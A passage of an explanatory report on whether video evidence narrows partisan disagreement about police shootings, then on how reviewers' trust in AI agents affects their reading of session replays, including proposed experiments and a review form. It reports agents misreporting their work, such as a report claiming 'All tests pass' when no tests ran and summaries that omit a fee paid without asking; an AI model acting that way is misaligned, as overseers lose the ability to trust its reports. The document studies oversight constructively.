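| Republicans: the shooting was not justified | 16% | 24% | 11% | 24% |

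After watching the videos, people in both parties became more willing to say something awkward for their own side. Independents moved on all four points. They were 20 percentage points more likely to say that Good hadn't followed orders and 11 percentage points more likely to say that the shooting wasn't justified. Biased assimilation would instead predict that Democrats and Republicans would each pick out the parts of the videos that suited them.

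YouGov acknowledges a flaw in the comparison. About 10% of the people offered the videos declined to watch, and YouGov left them out of the group shown the videos. The other half still includes people who would have declined. If those people hold different views, some of the difference between the groups may come from who was left out.

The consent rates limit how much this could matter. Among Democrats, 89% agreed to watch. Even if none of those who declined would have said that Good disobeyed, 42% of all Democrats offered the videos would have said so, still 15 points above the 27% in the other half. The dropped respondents therefore can't explain the Democratic shift. Among Republicans, 93% agreed, and the same calculation gives 22% calling the shooting unjustified, against 16% in the other half. This shift is less certain because chance alone could produce a gap of about 7 points if each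 half contained about 250 Republicans.

YouGov tried to correct for people declining to watch by looking only at those who had seen footage before, since 95% of them agreed to watch again. The Democratic shift fell from 20 points to 12, but the Republican shift on whether the shooting was justified rose from 8 to 13.

A second problem is that 73% of Americans said they had already seen video of the shooting. The experiment therefore mostly compares people who had just rewatched the shooting with people remembering it, perhaps from a different clip. It can't show what the public would have believed if nobody had filmed the shooting.

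The published percentages allow a rough estimate of the videos' effect on people who hadn't seen any footage before. Among those Democrats, the share saying that Good didn't follow orders seems to have been about 10% without the videos and about 60% with them. Among those Republicans, the share calling the shooting unjustified seems to have barely differed, at about 28% without the videos and 24% with them. These estimates probably rest on a few dozen people in each half, so only the first difference is large enough to take seriously. It suggests that footage can teach people a fact they hadn't heard, in this case that Good had driven off after an agent told her to get out.

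Some of the movement may also have come from people who started with no opinion. At least a quarter of Democrats did not say whether Good had obeyed or disobeyed orders. A video can narrow the gap between parties by helping such people choose an answer, even if no one who already had an opinion changes it.

YouGov highlighted a Democratic shift on only one statement. Striking results are more likely to make headlines, so the typical shift was probably smaller than those in the table. Respondents answered right after watching, so it is unclear whether the shifts lasted. Because no group read a written account instead, a paragraph of agreed facts might have had the same effect as the video.

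### Does clearer footage weaken the pull of party?

If party loyalty has more influence when a video is ambiguous, Republicans and Democrats should disagree less about what the video shows clearly. Answers to YouGov's questions about the Good shooting give some evidence on whether they do.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good obeyed the agents' orders | 25% | 4% | 21 |
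| ICE agents were injured | 4% | 54% | 50 |
| Good was trying to run over an agent | 3% | 53% | 50 |
| Her car made contact with an agent | 13% | 67% | 54 |
| Good threatened the agents | 3% | 61% | 58 |
| ICE acted unprofessionally | 90% | 17% | 73 |

The partisan gap is smallest on whether Good obeyed, which the video shows fairly clearly, and much larger on whether her car touched the agent, which the video leaves unclear. It is just as large on injuries, where most viewers had to rely on what officials told them. It is largest on professionalism, the question that depends most on judgment. One would expect this order if clear evidence limits partisan disagreement, though the gap on obedience is small partly because many Democrats were unsure.

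A second shooting in the same city seems to offer another test. On 24 January, 17 days after Good's death, two federal officers shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse. MPR News' *The fatal shooting of Alex Pretti* identifies them as Jesus Ochoa of the Border Patrol and Raymundo Gutierrez of Customs and Border Protection. Pretti's father, Michael, said in August that "the videos are pretty clear". If he is right and clearer video reduces disagreement, polls about Pretti should show less division between the parties than polls about Good.

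But a smaller gap would not show that clarity caused it. Good was in a moving car and Pretti was not, and Republicans might judge the two shootings differently for that reason alone. The polls about Pretti also came after the public argument about Good, and some respondents may have changed their minds about immigration enforcement in the meantime. Politicians may have defended one shooting more firmly than the other, and their supporters may have followed their lead.

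There is also a circularity, because people often call footage clear when few people dispute it. Sommers mentions three earlier cases that illustrate this. In 2015 a bystander's film showed Walter Scott running away from the South Carolina officer who shot him, although the officer had said he feared for his life. Prosecutors quickly charged the officer with murder, and other police did not rally behind him. The same year, a body camera contradicted a Cincinnati officer's story about killing Samuel DuBose, and the prosecutor said he would probably have believed the officer without it. Many people also found the 2014 film of a New York officer choking Eric Garner damning, but a grand jury declined to indict the officer.

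A better test would have people who know nothing about the shootings rate how clear each film is, perhaps without being told which agency was involved. Pollsters could then repeat YouGov's experiment with both films and see whether the clearer one moved people further towards the other party's view. Because people would be randomly assigned to watch or not, differences between the two victims or the two weeks could not explain the shift measured for each film.

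Researchers also cannot yet check the public's answers against an official account, because neither shooting had a final official finding as of 1 October. In July, federal officials gave Minnesota investigators hard drives of previously withheld evidence in both cases (Wermus, 2026, *Metro Surge shootings*). In September, the decision on criminal charges was still an issue in the race for county prosecutor (Sledge, 2026, *Decision on Charging Renee Good and Alex Pretti’s Killers Looms Over Minneapolis*). On 1 October, Blume (2026) described the investigations as "far from over" in *Minneapolis ICE shootings*.

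### Three claims about video

Apart from Sommers's finding on certitude, little of the evidence here suggests that video polarises viewers. The effect of attitudes was never clearly larger after the video than after a written version, and YouGov's respondents moved towards the other side's account of the Good shooting. The finding on certitude supports a narrower worry. If footage makes some jurors surer of themselves, they may be less willing to compromise, even if it doesn't push their opinions further apart.

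In YouGov's experiment, two brief clips shifted answers by 8 to 20 points, mostly among people who had already seen footage. This conflicts with the claim that video changes nothing, which relies on Sommers's interaction tests. Those tests had too few participants to prove that video and text are equal. Attitudes do, however, still predict people's judgements after they have watched.

The evidence best supports the claim that video narrows the gap a little. After watching, 76% of Republicans still did not call the shooting of Good unjustified. The evidence for narrowing comes mainly from one poll, which measured opinions minutes after the film. How much footage helps probably depends on what people would have relied on without it. In Study Two, the slope for factual judgements was 0.16 after the video and 0.40 after the officer's account alone, though Sommers did not assign the second group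 at random. This comparison may matter most when the person arrested has died, because without a recording a jury may hear only the officer's account.

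## Trust in an AI agent and the reading of its session replays

Someone who gives a task to a computer-use agent often has two accounts of what happened, the agent's own summary and a session replay recorded by the system. No published study appears to have measured or manipulated people's trust in an agent and then asked them to review the same replay or action log. The evidence on whether trust changes what reviewers report is therefore indirect, and comes from surveys of programmers, experiments that put different labels on identical work, and small studies of people checking what an agent did.

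Researchers worried about misplaced trust in machines long before AI agents existed. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, trace the concern to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", the observation that automation turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the practice they need to step in. Later researchers described automation bias, in which people defer to a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence, and algorithm aversion, in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it does better than a person. This research gives reasons to expect both too much trust and too little, but it mostly concerns systems that didn't write accounts of their own work.

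### What code reviewers report about their trust

Much of the recent evidence comes from programming, where a colleague reviews a proposed change to shared software, called a pull request, before it takes effect. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers from 31 countries, asking each of them matching questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI.

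Of these reviewers, 64.9% initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, 24.3% trusted both equally, and 10.9% trusted AI-written changes more. Asked what they would do if part of a change was probably right but they had no time to verify it, 19.4% said they would block a human-written change until someone resolved the doubt, and 43.9% said they would block an AI-written one.

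These are stated attitudes and intentions. Rahman and colleagues didn't show anyone a faulty change, so they can't tell whether reviewers with less trust find more errors or just object more often. Their respondents also compared human-written and AI-written changes in general, whereas this section is about how a trusting and a distrusting reviewer would read the work of one agent. Still, the spread of answers suggests that two people who review the same AI-written change may start from quite different attitudes. People who had reviewed more AI-written changes reported a slightly smaller gap in trust, but the relationship was weak, so experience explains little of that spread.

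Asking the same reviewers about AI-written and human-written code changes may exaggerate the difference in their ratings. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they were to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed automated tests. For changes that reorganise code without altering what it does, 146 reviewers rated the AI-written version lower than the human-written one and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, 81 rated the AI-written version lower and 39 rated it higher. The paper describes these differences as upper bounds on the effect of authorship, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned additional human explanation.

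### The same work under different labels

Kahan and colleagues showed one protest film under two labels, and Rahman and colleagues summarise three experiments that did the same with code. In the first, Huang and colleagues labelled code changes as the work of a man, a woman or a machine, and recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 37 students. The students accepted machine-labelled changes slightly less often, but the supposed machine was an automatic repair tool that predates current language models.

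Tang and colleagues told some of their 28 participants that a language model had written the code they were checking. Those participants put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better on some measures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that participants could not reliably recognise machine-written code without help, so they probably would not have known its source without being told.

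The largest of the three experiments is *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026). Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject a suggested revision, labelled it as human or AI work, and varied the complexity of the code. The label made no detectable difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Reviewers who say they trust AI-written code less may therefore not treat it differently when deciding, at least for a short revision they can accept with one click.

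Label experiments outside programming are just as mixed:

- *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested one article on a representative sample of British adults. People thought it less accurate when it had an AI label, but the label had limited effects beyond that.
- In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), readers chose between literary texts by people and by AI. When the researchers swapped the labels, readers chose the AI text 61.5% of the time.
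- *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports the opposite for relationship advice. Participants rated AI-written advice higher than human-written advice whichever label it had.

Only one of these experiments comes close to testing prior attitudes. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had 254 people read a story of about 200 words labelled as human-written, AI-written or neither. The labels had no reliable effect on average. But people with a more positive attitude to AI were more willing to recommend a story labelled as AI-written, while their attitude made no such difference to stories labelled as human-written. If trust affects how people read an agent's replay, the same pattern should appear there. However, this finding concerns taste, and readers' opinions of a story can't be checked against a right answer.

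Most label experiments share that limitation. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that many keep the real source constant, usually by using only human-made items. Researchers can then measure how much a label changes people's ratings, but not whether it makes people better or worse at noticing a fault.

### What a record of success or failure does

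Reviewers can learn from a label what made the work, and from a record how well that maker has done before. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which participants talked to an AI assistant that had been helpful, unhelpful or mixed in earlier conversations. In the first experiment, participants received feedback after each conversation, and assistants with better records were then more persuasive. The second recruited 144 psychology undergraduates and gave them no feedback. At the end, the assistants were highly persuasive in all three conditions, even the one in which they had been consistently unhelpful.

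This suggests that people's trust reflects a system's record only if they learn how its past work turned out. An office that never tells reviewers which approved sessions later caused trouble can't expect their trust to be accurate. Existing beliefs also helped, as the odds that the assistant persuaded participants fell by about a quarter for each extra ten points of confidence in their initial answer.

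Dissanayake and colleagues came closer to agent review. They gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the researchers arranged for the agent's code to contain a silent defect, one that passed the automatic checks. In another two the code visibly failed the checks, and in the other two it was correct. Participants missed 43 of 71 silent defects, and in 79% of those cases they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

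Dissanayake and colleagues varied the order of the tasks, so some participants met a silent defect just after the agent had visibly failed. These participants caught 12 of 24 defects. When a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect, participants caught 1 of 11. A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. The evidence is thin, because the 11 tasks came from six people and some defects were much harder to catch than others (participants caught 8% in one task and 75% in another). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. But participants who had not yet seen a visible failure caught about 39%, so the 1 in 11 may partly be due to chance.

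Participants caught 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen the results of their first three solutions. Feedback may explain the improvement, but so could practice.

Interviews suggest that, outside the laboratory, a reviewer's attitude toward an agent may come from the agent's own record as well as from hearsay. One person told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner recalled becoming more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

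People also don't necessarily have a single level of trust in an agent. The 20 students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) rated their trust in one agent differently for different tasks. They were comfortable letting it give advice, but when it drafted emails they strongly preferred to approve its actions first. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a survey of 153 chatbot users, found a weak positive correlation (0.19) between trust and oversight, so the more trusting users reported slightly more oversight. A questionnaire about someone's general trust in AI may therefore predict little about how they review a particular session.

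*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) describes a design much closer to watching a replay. Participants rated their trust in an AI model, watched a video that stayed on the screen, saw the model's answer to a question about it, and rated their trust again. The more a participant trusted the model after seeing its answer, the more willing they were to delegate such tasks to it. The study did not measure whether participants noticed when the model described the video wrongly.

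### How people check an agent's trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which groups of 12 employees of a large technology company checked the work of a computer-use agent. They could consult screenshots and a trace, the step-by-step text the agent produces as it works.

In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Only half of the participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

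In the second study, participants judged whether an agent's answer was correct. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the process looked reasonable. They identified 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed between the two displays. One participant reported that they would double-check if the agent took a different path from their own. This rule is sensible, but it fails when the reviewer would have made the same mistake.

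*How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar finding by Rosbach and colleagues. In that study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI system's estimate. They gave more weight to an inaccurate AI estimate when it agreed with their own initial error. This resembles biased assimilation, but the prior belief was about the tissue, not the AI. A reviewer of a replay may approve a step because she shares the agent's mistaken assumption, even if she has little trust in the agent.

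What reviewers notice also depends on where they look. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) supervised an agent on a split screen, with its written plan on one side and its live actions on the other. Eight of them described switching back and forth, and they often missed actions while reading. A trusting reviewer might spend more time on the text and a distrusting one on the screenshots, in which case they would differ at the first of the five steps between watching and reaching a verdict. None of these studies measured trust beforehand and compared trusting reviewers with distrusting ones.

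### How a replay differs from police video

Trust in an agent can rest on better evidence than trust in an officer on film. The officer is usually a stranger to the viewer, but the same agent may have completed hundreds of sessions that a reviewer can look up. A reviewer who carefully checks 200 of them and finds no fault can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% are faulty. This estimate applies to the next session only if the task resembles the earlier ones and the underlying model hasn't changed. If both conditions hold, she has good reason to expect the next session to be sound, and it would be odd to call that bias.

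A replay also often has an end state that someone can check, such as whether a file is in the right folder. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) scores agents this way, using the actions they carried out, their permissions and the resulting changes in the system. Language models and people judge what those records can't settle. Nobody can check in the same way whether an officer in a video was really afraid.

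The end state of a session doesn't always show whether the agent worked properly. In an example from *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), agents had to find the right email and mark it with a star. A careful reference run first opened two similar emails to rule them out. Two agents starred the right email without opening the others, so they didn't have enough information to know it was the right one. Two reviewers could agree on every click in these sessions and still disagree about whether the agents had worked properly. Asif and colleagues add that an action can be permitted early in a session and prohibited later, for instance because the authorisation has expired. A reviewer who looks only at the result might not notice the change.

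The agent's own summary complicates the reading of a session replay. Most police footage has no such summary, though an officer's written report plays a similar part. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions, using 5,851 real sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to only about one action in eleven.

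Some reports were also wrong. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass", although it had run no tests and had only read and searched files. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than what it did. A reviewer who reads the report first would therefore start with the most misleading expectations about the sessions in which the agent improvised most. In the body-camera experiment with the false police report, people drew conclusions from the report even after watching the footage. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied only the texts, so it's unclear whether agents' reports have the same effect on people.

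A report can also leave out an important choice, such as an assumption the agent made when its instructions were incomplete. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a test of whether monitors can find such choices in long sessions. A reviewer who trusts the agent may have no reason to look for them.

Group loyalty is probably weaker here than in disputes about the police, because few people risk falling out with friends by admitting that a software agent sent a file to the wrong address. But a manager who persuaded her company to buy the agent may want it to look good, and an employee who fears that it will replace him may want it to look bad. Attitudes to AI could also become a mark of group membership, as attitudes to masks did, but none of these studies tested that. For now, differences in experience and expectation are the more likely reason that reviewers of the same replay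 disagree.

### An invented example of two groups of reviewers

Suppose that two groups review the same replays, with invented numbers. Trusting reviewers flag 50% of the faulty replays and 5% of the sound ones, while distrusting reviewers flag 79% and 20%. The distrusting group's higher rate of catching faults doesn't show that distrust makes people better at spotting them, because that group also flags more of the sound replays.

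Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, separates two things that affect how often people flag a replay. Suppose that a reviewer's impressions of how suspicious sound and faulty replays look follow two bell curves of the same width, with the curve for faulty replays centred on a higher value. The reviewer flags any replay that looks more suspicious than some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is how far the cut-off lies above the midpoint between those centres, so a reviewer with a higher criterion needs more evidence before flagging a replay.

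d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of faulty replays the reviewers flag, and F is the share of sound replays they flag. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645.

| Reviewers | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 50% | 5% | 0.000 | −1.645 | 1.645 | 0.82 |
| Distrusting | 79% | 20% | 0.806 | −0.842 | 1.648 | 0.02 |

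Sensitivity is about 1.65 for both groups, so they are equally good at telling faulty replays from sound ones. The distrusting reviewers need less evidence before they flag a replay, so they catch more faults but also flag more sound replays.

When a reviewer misses a fault, a wrong payment goes out or a confidential file stays with someone who shouldn't have it. When she flags a sound session, someone has to recheck it while the work waits, and colleagues may start to ignore her flags. Which group does better depends on how serious these consequences are and on how many replays are faulty. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 replays.

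| Faulty replays | Missed faults: trusting / distrusting | False alarms: trusting / distrusting | Extra false alarms for each extra fault caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 / 2 | 50 / 198 | 51 |
| 100 | 50 / 21 | 45 / 180 | 4.7 |
| 500 | 250 / 105 | 25 / 100 | 0.5 |

If 100 of 1,000 replays are faulty, distrust is better than trust only if a missed fault does more than about 4.7 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is probably true of bank transfers but probably not of formatting a spreadsheet. The share of correct verdicts would be a poor guide to whether distrust is better. With 500 faulty replays, distrusting reviewers are right 79.5% of the time and trusting reviewers 72.5%. With 100, distrusting reviewers are right 79.9% of the time and trusting reviewers 90.5%. A laboratory study that makes half of its replays faulty could therefore make distrust look better than it would be in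 an office where fewer replays are faulty.

Both groups may be reasoning well from different beliefs. If a reviewer thinks misses and false alarms are equally bad, and expects a share p of the replays to be faulty, her best criterion is ln((1 − p)/p) divided by d′. A criterion of 0.82 is best for someone who expects about 21% of the replays to be faulty, and a criterion of 0.02 for someone who expects about 49%. The groups could settle their disagreement about this share by checking the agent's record.

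However, a difference in criterion doesn't show that both groups saw the same events. The percentages would be the same if distrust made every replay, including the sound ones, look a little more suspicious. Researchers would have to ask the reviewers what happened on the screen.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could test whether trust changes how people read a replay by randomly varying reviewers' trust in the agent and using replays whose faults they already know. They would make two versions of each recording of a real session. For example, the agent might send a contract to the right one of two clients with similar names in the sound version and to the other client in the faulty version, with everything else the same. Each reviewer would see one version of each session.

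Before watching, one group of reviewers would read that the agent had succeeded in 96 of 100 earlier tasks, and another that it had succeeded in 61 of 100. A third group would read nothing about its record. The researchers could avoid lying by taking the two figures from an easy and a hard set of tasks that the agent had attempted. They would then ask reviewers how many of the sessions they expected to be faulty, to check that the trust cue had worked and to calculate the best criterion for someone with those expectations.

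After each replay, reviewers would answer factual questions with known answers, such as "Which address did the agent send the contract to?" and "Did the agent open the client's record first?" Some true answers should make the agent look good and others bad, because otherwise a more careful group could look biased, as in Sommers's Study One. Reviewers would then answer an evaluative question, such as whether the agent should have asked for confirmation, and decide whether to flag the session. The replay viewer could also log which screenshots they opened and for how long.

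| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The low-trust group flags more faulty and more sound replays, and both groups answer the factual items alike | Trust changed the criterion, not the account of events |
| The low-trust group flags more faulty replays but no more sound ones | Distrust made people check more carefully, so sensitivity rose |
| The low-trust group reports errors that didn't happen, or the high-trust group denies errors that did | Trust changed the account of events |
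| The groups differ only on whether the agent should have asked | Trust changed the standard for good conduct |
| The groups don't differ at all | The cue was too weak, or trust matters little for these replays |

Researchers have already tried most parts of this experiment separately. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), they inserted errors into an AI system's written reasoning and asked people to identify the faulty step and say how far they would rely on the reasoning. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each agent session. They were right 93% of the time with one display and 80% with another, so people make enough factual mistakes for a bias to show up. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment that measured sensitivity and response bias among people taking a difficult quiz with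 a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Participants in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) rated their trust after reading simulated agent logs, whereas this experiment needs the trust ratings first.

Sample size would matter, as it did for Sommers's comparison of video and text. If the groups' true rates of flagging faulty replays were 50% and 79%, about 40 independent judgements per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other answered a factual item correctly, the same chance of detection would require about 680 independent answers per group. Researchers would need more answers if each reviewer answered several items, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

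The researchers could also show a random half of each group the agent's summary before the replay. If the summary contained a false claim, they could test whether trusting reviewers were more likely to repeat it as something they had seen.

As in the survey Sommers used, the researchers should also measure existing attitudes, by recruiting some people who already use the agent and asking them a few weeks beforehand how much they trust it. If existing trust predicted mistakes on the factual items but the assigned cue did not affect them, the cue might be too weak, or something associated with trust, such as knowing less about the task, might be causing the mistakes.

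## Review procedures that might limit the effect of prior attitudes

Courts already show police video to juries, and companies already have staff check agents' sessions, so both need review procedures now. Most tests of the procedures below used written cases or fingerprints, and only a few used video. None seems to have tested whether a procedure reduces the effect of trust on how people read a session replay.

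An invented replay helps to compare these procedures. An employee asks an agent to book a hotel room for the night of 12 March. At 2:10 in the replay the agent selects 13 March, and at 2:31 it confirms the booking. At 3:20 it reopens the booking and changes the date to 12 March, for which the hotel charges £15. The agent ends with the summary "Your room is booked for 12 March." A trusting reviewer might write that the agent caught its own slip, while a distrusting one might write that it booked the wrong night and spent money without asking, and both descriptions would fit the recording.

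### Telling viewers where to look

Pacific Standard's *Let’s Watch the Video—and Confirm Our Prejudices* describes 2014 eye-tracking experiments in which attitudes to the police divided only the viewers who kept their eyes on the officer. This suggests that it may help to tell viewers to look at the whole scene. In their conference talk *Seen of the Crime*, Granot and Balcetis (2020) argued that instructions to attend to video evidence can reduce bias between groups in legal judgements. Researchers have also piloted an instruction to think about what a scene leaves out. The results suggest it might bring viewers of body-camera footage closer to viewers of dashboard footage of the same event, but a pilot is weak evidence.

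A fuller picture of the event may help reviewers, because instructions can't show them what the camera missed. Jones, Crozier and Strange (2019), in *Look there!*, found that people who watched an encounter through the officer's body camera thought his behaviour more justified than people who watched surveillance footage of it. In a second study, body camera footage led to more favourable judgments of the officer in only one of four encounters. Research on filmed interrogations also supports showing a fuller picture. According to Jones et al., viewers who see only the suspect think the confession more voluntary, while viewers who see the suspect and the detective equally judge it much as readers of a transcript do.

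The usual problem with a replay is too much material. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 sessions of agents working on websites and found that only about three steps in twelve helped to trace the agent's answer. The researchers built a tool that picks out the relevant pages, and 14 people completed checks faster with it. But the tool missed about one relevant page in seven, and the study's definition of relevance excluded failed attempts. A tool built on that definition might leave out the booking for 13 March, because the final answer doesn't depend on it.

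### Considering the opposite, and warnings

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, ran two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Participants who were told to consider the opposite possibility, or whose materials drew attention to it, showed less bias than those told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. A reviewer of the hotel session could ask herself how she would describe the £15 charge if an agent she disliked had paid it.

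*The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, a study of how companies rate suppliers, comes closer to the problem of an agent's record. People who had started from a high score rated the supplier 6.21 on cost, or 5.75 if they also had to consider the opposite. Their stated likelihood of using the supplier again fell from 74% to 68%, but their rating of its service barely changed. The two differences the researchers counted as significant are significant only on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than a two-sided test.

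The technique may also work for an unhelpful reason. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that people who consider an alternative may compromise between the two views, or feel less certain and choose a middle answer. A middle answer may be sensible when the question is whether the agent should have asked before paying, but it doesn't help when the question is which date the agent selected.

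*What happened and what proves you wrong?* (Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which concluded that warning investigators about confirmation bias is not enough to reduce it. One reason may be the bias blind spot. *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* surveyed more than 400 forensic scientists in 21 countries. Most agreed that bias is a problem in their field, but few believed that it affected them.

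Training can work better in some settings. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reports success with awareness training for people who had read about a research study and then learned that it was made up. Those people knew which belief to discard, but a reviewer who trusts an agent too much is not told that their trust is misplaced.

### Facts before judgements

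Lenz and colleagues ran the closest test of asking for facts first. They gave 293 current and future German police officers a written case based on a real wrongful conviction, in which a man with a suspicious past had confessed to a murder. Half named the most likely suspect, and half outlined two possible accounts of the events. All then read that the man could have been at the scene for at most seven minutes. Some had to list how this supported their first answer, and others how it contradicted it.

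Neither instruction made the officers more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 100, average ratings of the innocent man's guilt were between 42 and 45 in all four groups. The officers who began with what happened did propose further steps that focused more on evidence than on a suspect, and those who looked for contradictions proposed more steps that would test their assumptions. But these effects shrank and became uncertain when the researchers counted only the 237 officers who had followed both instructions. There may also have been little bias to remove, since people in a pilot study thought the man only slightly more likely to be guilty than an unknown person.

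Nobody seems to have tested this order of questions on video. Its main advantage may be that it leaves a record to check. If a reviewer writes "2:10, selects 13 March" before giving a verdict, a colleague can compare that line with the screenshot. Reviewers should also write down beforehand what would count as success, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's idea of a correct result often changed while they worked with the agent.

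### Hiding what the reviewer doesn't need

Forensic scientists have the most experience withholding information from people who judge evidence. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early demonstration in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found such effects in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

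Linear sequential unmasking is a procedure meant to limit bias in forensic examination. An examiner first analyses only the fingerprint from the crime scene and records her conclusions and confidence. She then sees the suspect's print, with limits on what she may change afterwards. *Biased and Biasing* applies the idea to detectives, recommending that they watch camera recordings before they read witness statements. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from CSAFE, a US centre for forensic statistics, offers laboratories a worksheet for planning the order in which examiners see information.

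The evidence that context biases examiners is stronger than the evidence that hiding it helps. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* reports that novices were no longer swayed by context when they compared prints in a line-up, which includes prints known not to match. The body-camera experiment with the false police report partly tests the effect of hiding context from people watching video, because only some viewers received the report. Discover's *Even with police body cam footage witnesses can be misled* says the report misled those viewers even though the footage didn't support it. But even without the report, viewers can see that the man in uniform is a police officer, which is much harder to hide than an AI agent's name, so their attitudes to the police can still affect them.

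Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, gives a test for deciding what to hide from an examiner. Information is relevant to her task if it changes how likely her observations would be under one of the competing explanations. A curved surface can distort a fingerprint, so she should know if the print came from one. A confession makes guilt more likely but doesn't change how similar the prints would look if the suspect had left them, or if he hadn't. By the same test, the reviewer of the hotel session needs the employee's request and the company's spending rules, but not the agent's success rate.

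### Deliberation

Kahan and colleagues argued that the Supreme Court had kept people who saw the chase differently from informing other jurors and perhaps changing their minds. They didn't test this, because their respondents answered alone. Dutch police use a related procedure in which an investigator from outside the team challenges its theory. Lenz and colleagues report that it can encourage critical thinking, but the effects are subtle and depend on how open the team's leader is to criticism.

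Reviewers should reach their own conclusions before they talk, since knowing a colleague's decision can bias a judgement. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two of the researchers labelled the steps in each agent session separately and then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement before the discussion was high, at 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they were colleagues on the same project, and nobody measured their trust in the agents.

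Pairing people with different attitudes on every session would take a lot of reviewers' time. Suppose one trusting and one distrusting reviewer from the earlier invented example watch the same 1,000 replays, of which 100 are faulty. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 50 faulty replays and 207 sound ones, leaving 257 cases to discuss. They will also both miss about 10 faulty replays, which they would not catch by discussing their disagreements.

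### A review form for the hotel booking

The form below combines these procedures. The reviewer can't see the agent's name, record, reasoning messages or summary until step 5, and a second person reviews only the sessions where the accounts don't match.

| Step | What the reviewer sees | What she writes about the hotel session |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements | The request and the company's rules | One room, night of 12 March; the agent must ask before paying any fee |
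| 2. Timed facts | Screenshots and action log | 2:10 selects 13 March; 2:31 confirms; 3:20 changes to 12 March; £15 charged |
| 3. End state | The hotel's booking record and the card account | One booking, 12 March; £15 fee paid |
| 4. Judgement | Her own answers so far | Right date, but the agent broke the rule on fees; 90% confident. Same answer if the agent were one she disliked |
| 5. Comparison | The agent's summary and reasoning messages | The summary is true but omits the first booking and the fee |
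| 6. Second review | Nothing new | Sent on, because the summary omits a charge |

The first reviewer can add to her answers after step 5 but can't overwrite them. The second reviewer, ideally someone with a different level of trust in the agent, completes steps 1 to 4 without seeing the first set of answers. If the two reviewers disagree about a fact, they open the screenshot from that time. If they disagree about whether £15 matters, the company needs a clearer rule.

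Steps 2 and 3 catch different things. *ReUseIt* (2025) reports that users wanted confirmation of what the agent said it had done, and suggests flagging any summary that doesn't match the screen. That would catch a false claim, but here the summary matches the final screen, and only the timed facts show the detour through 13 March.

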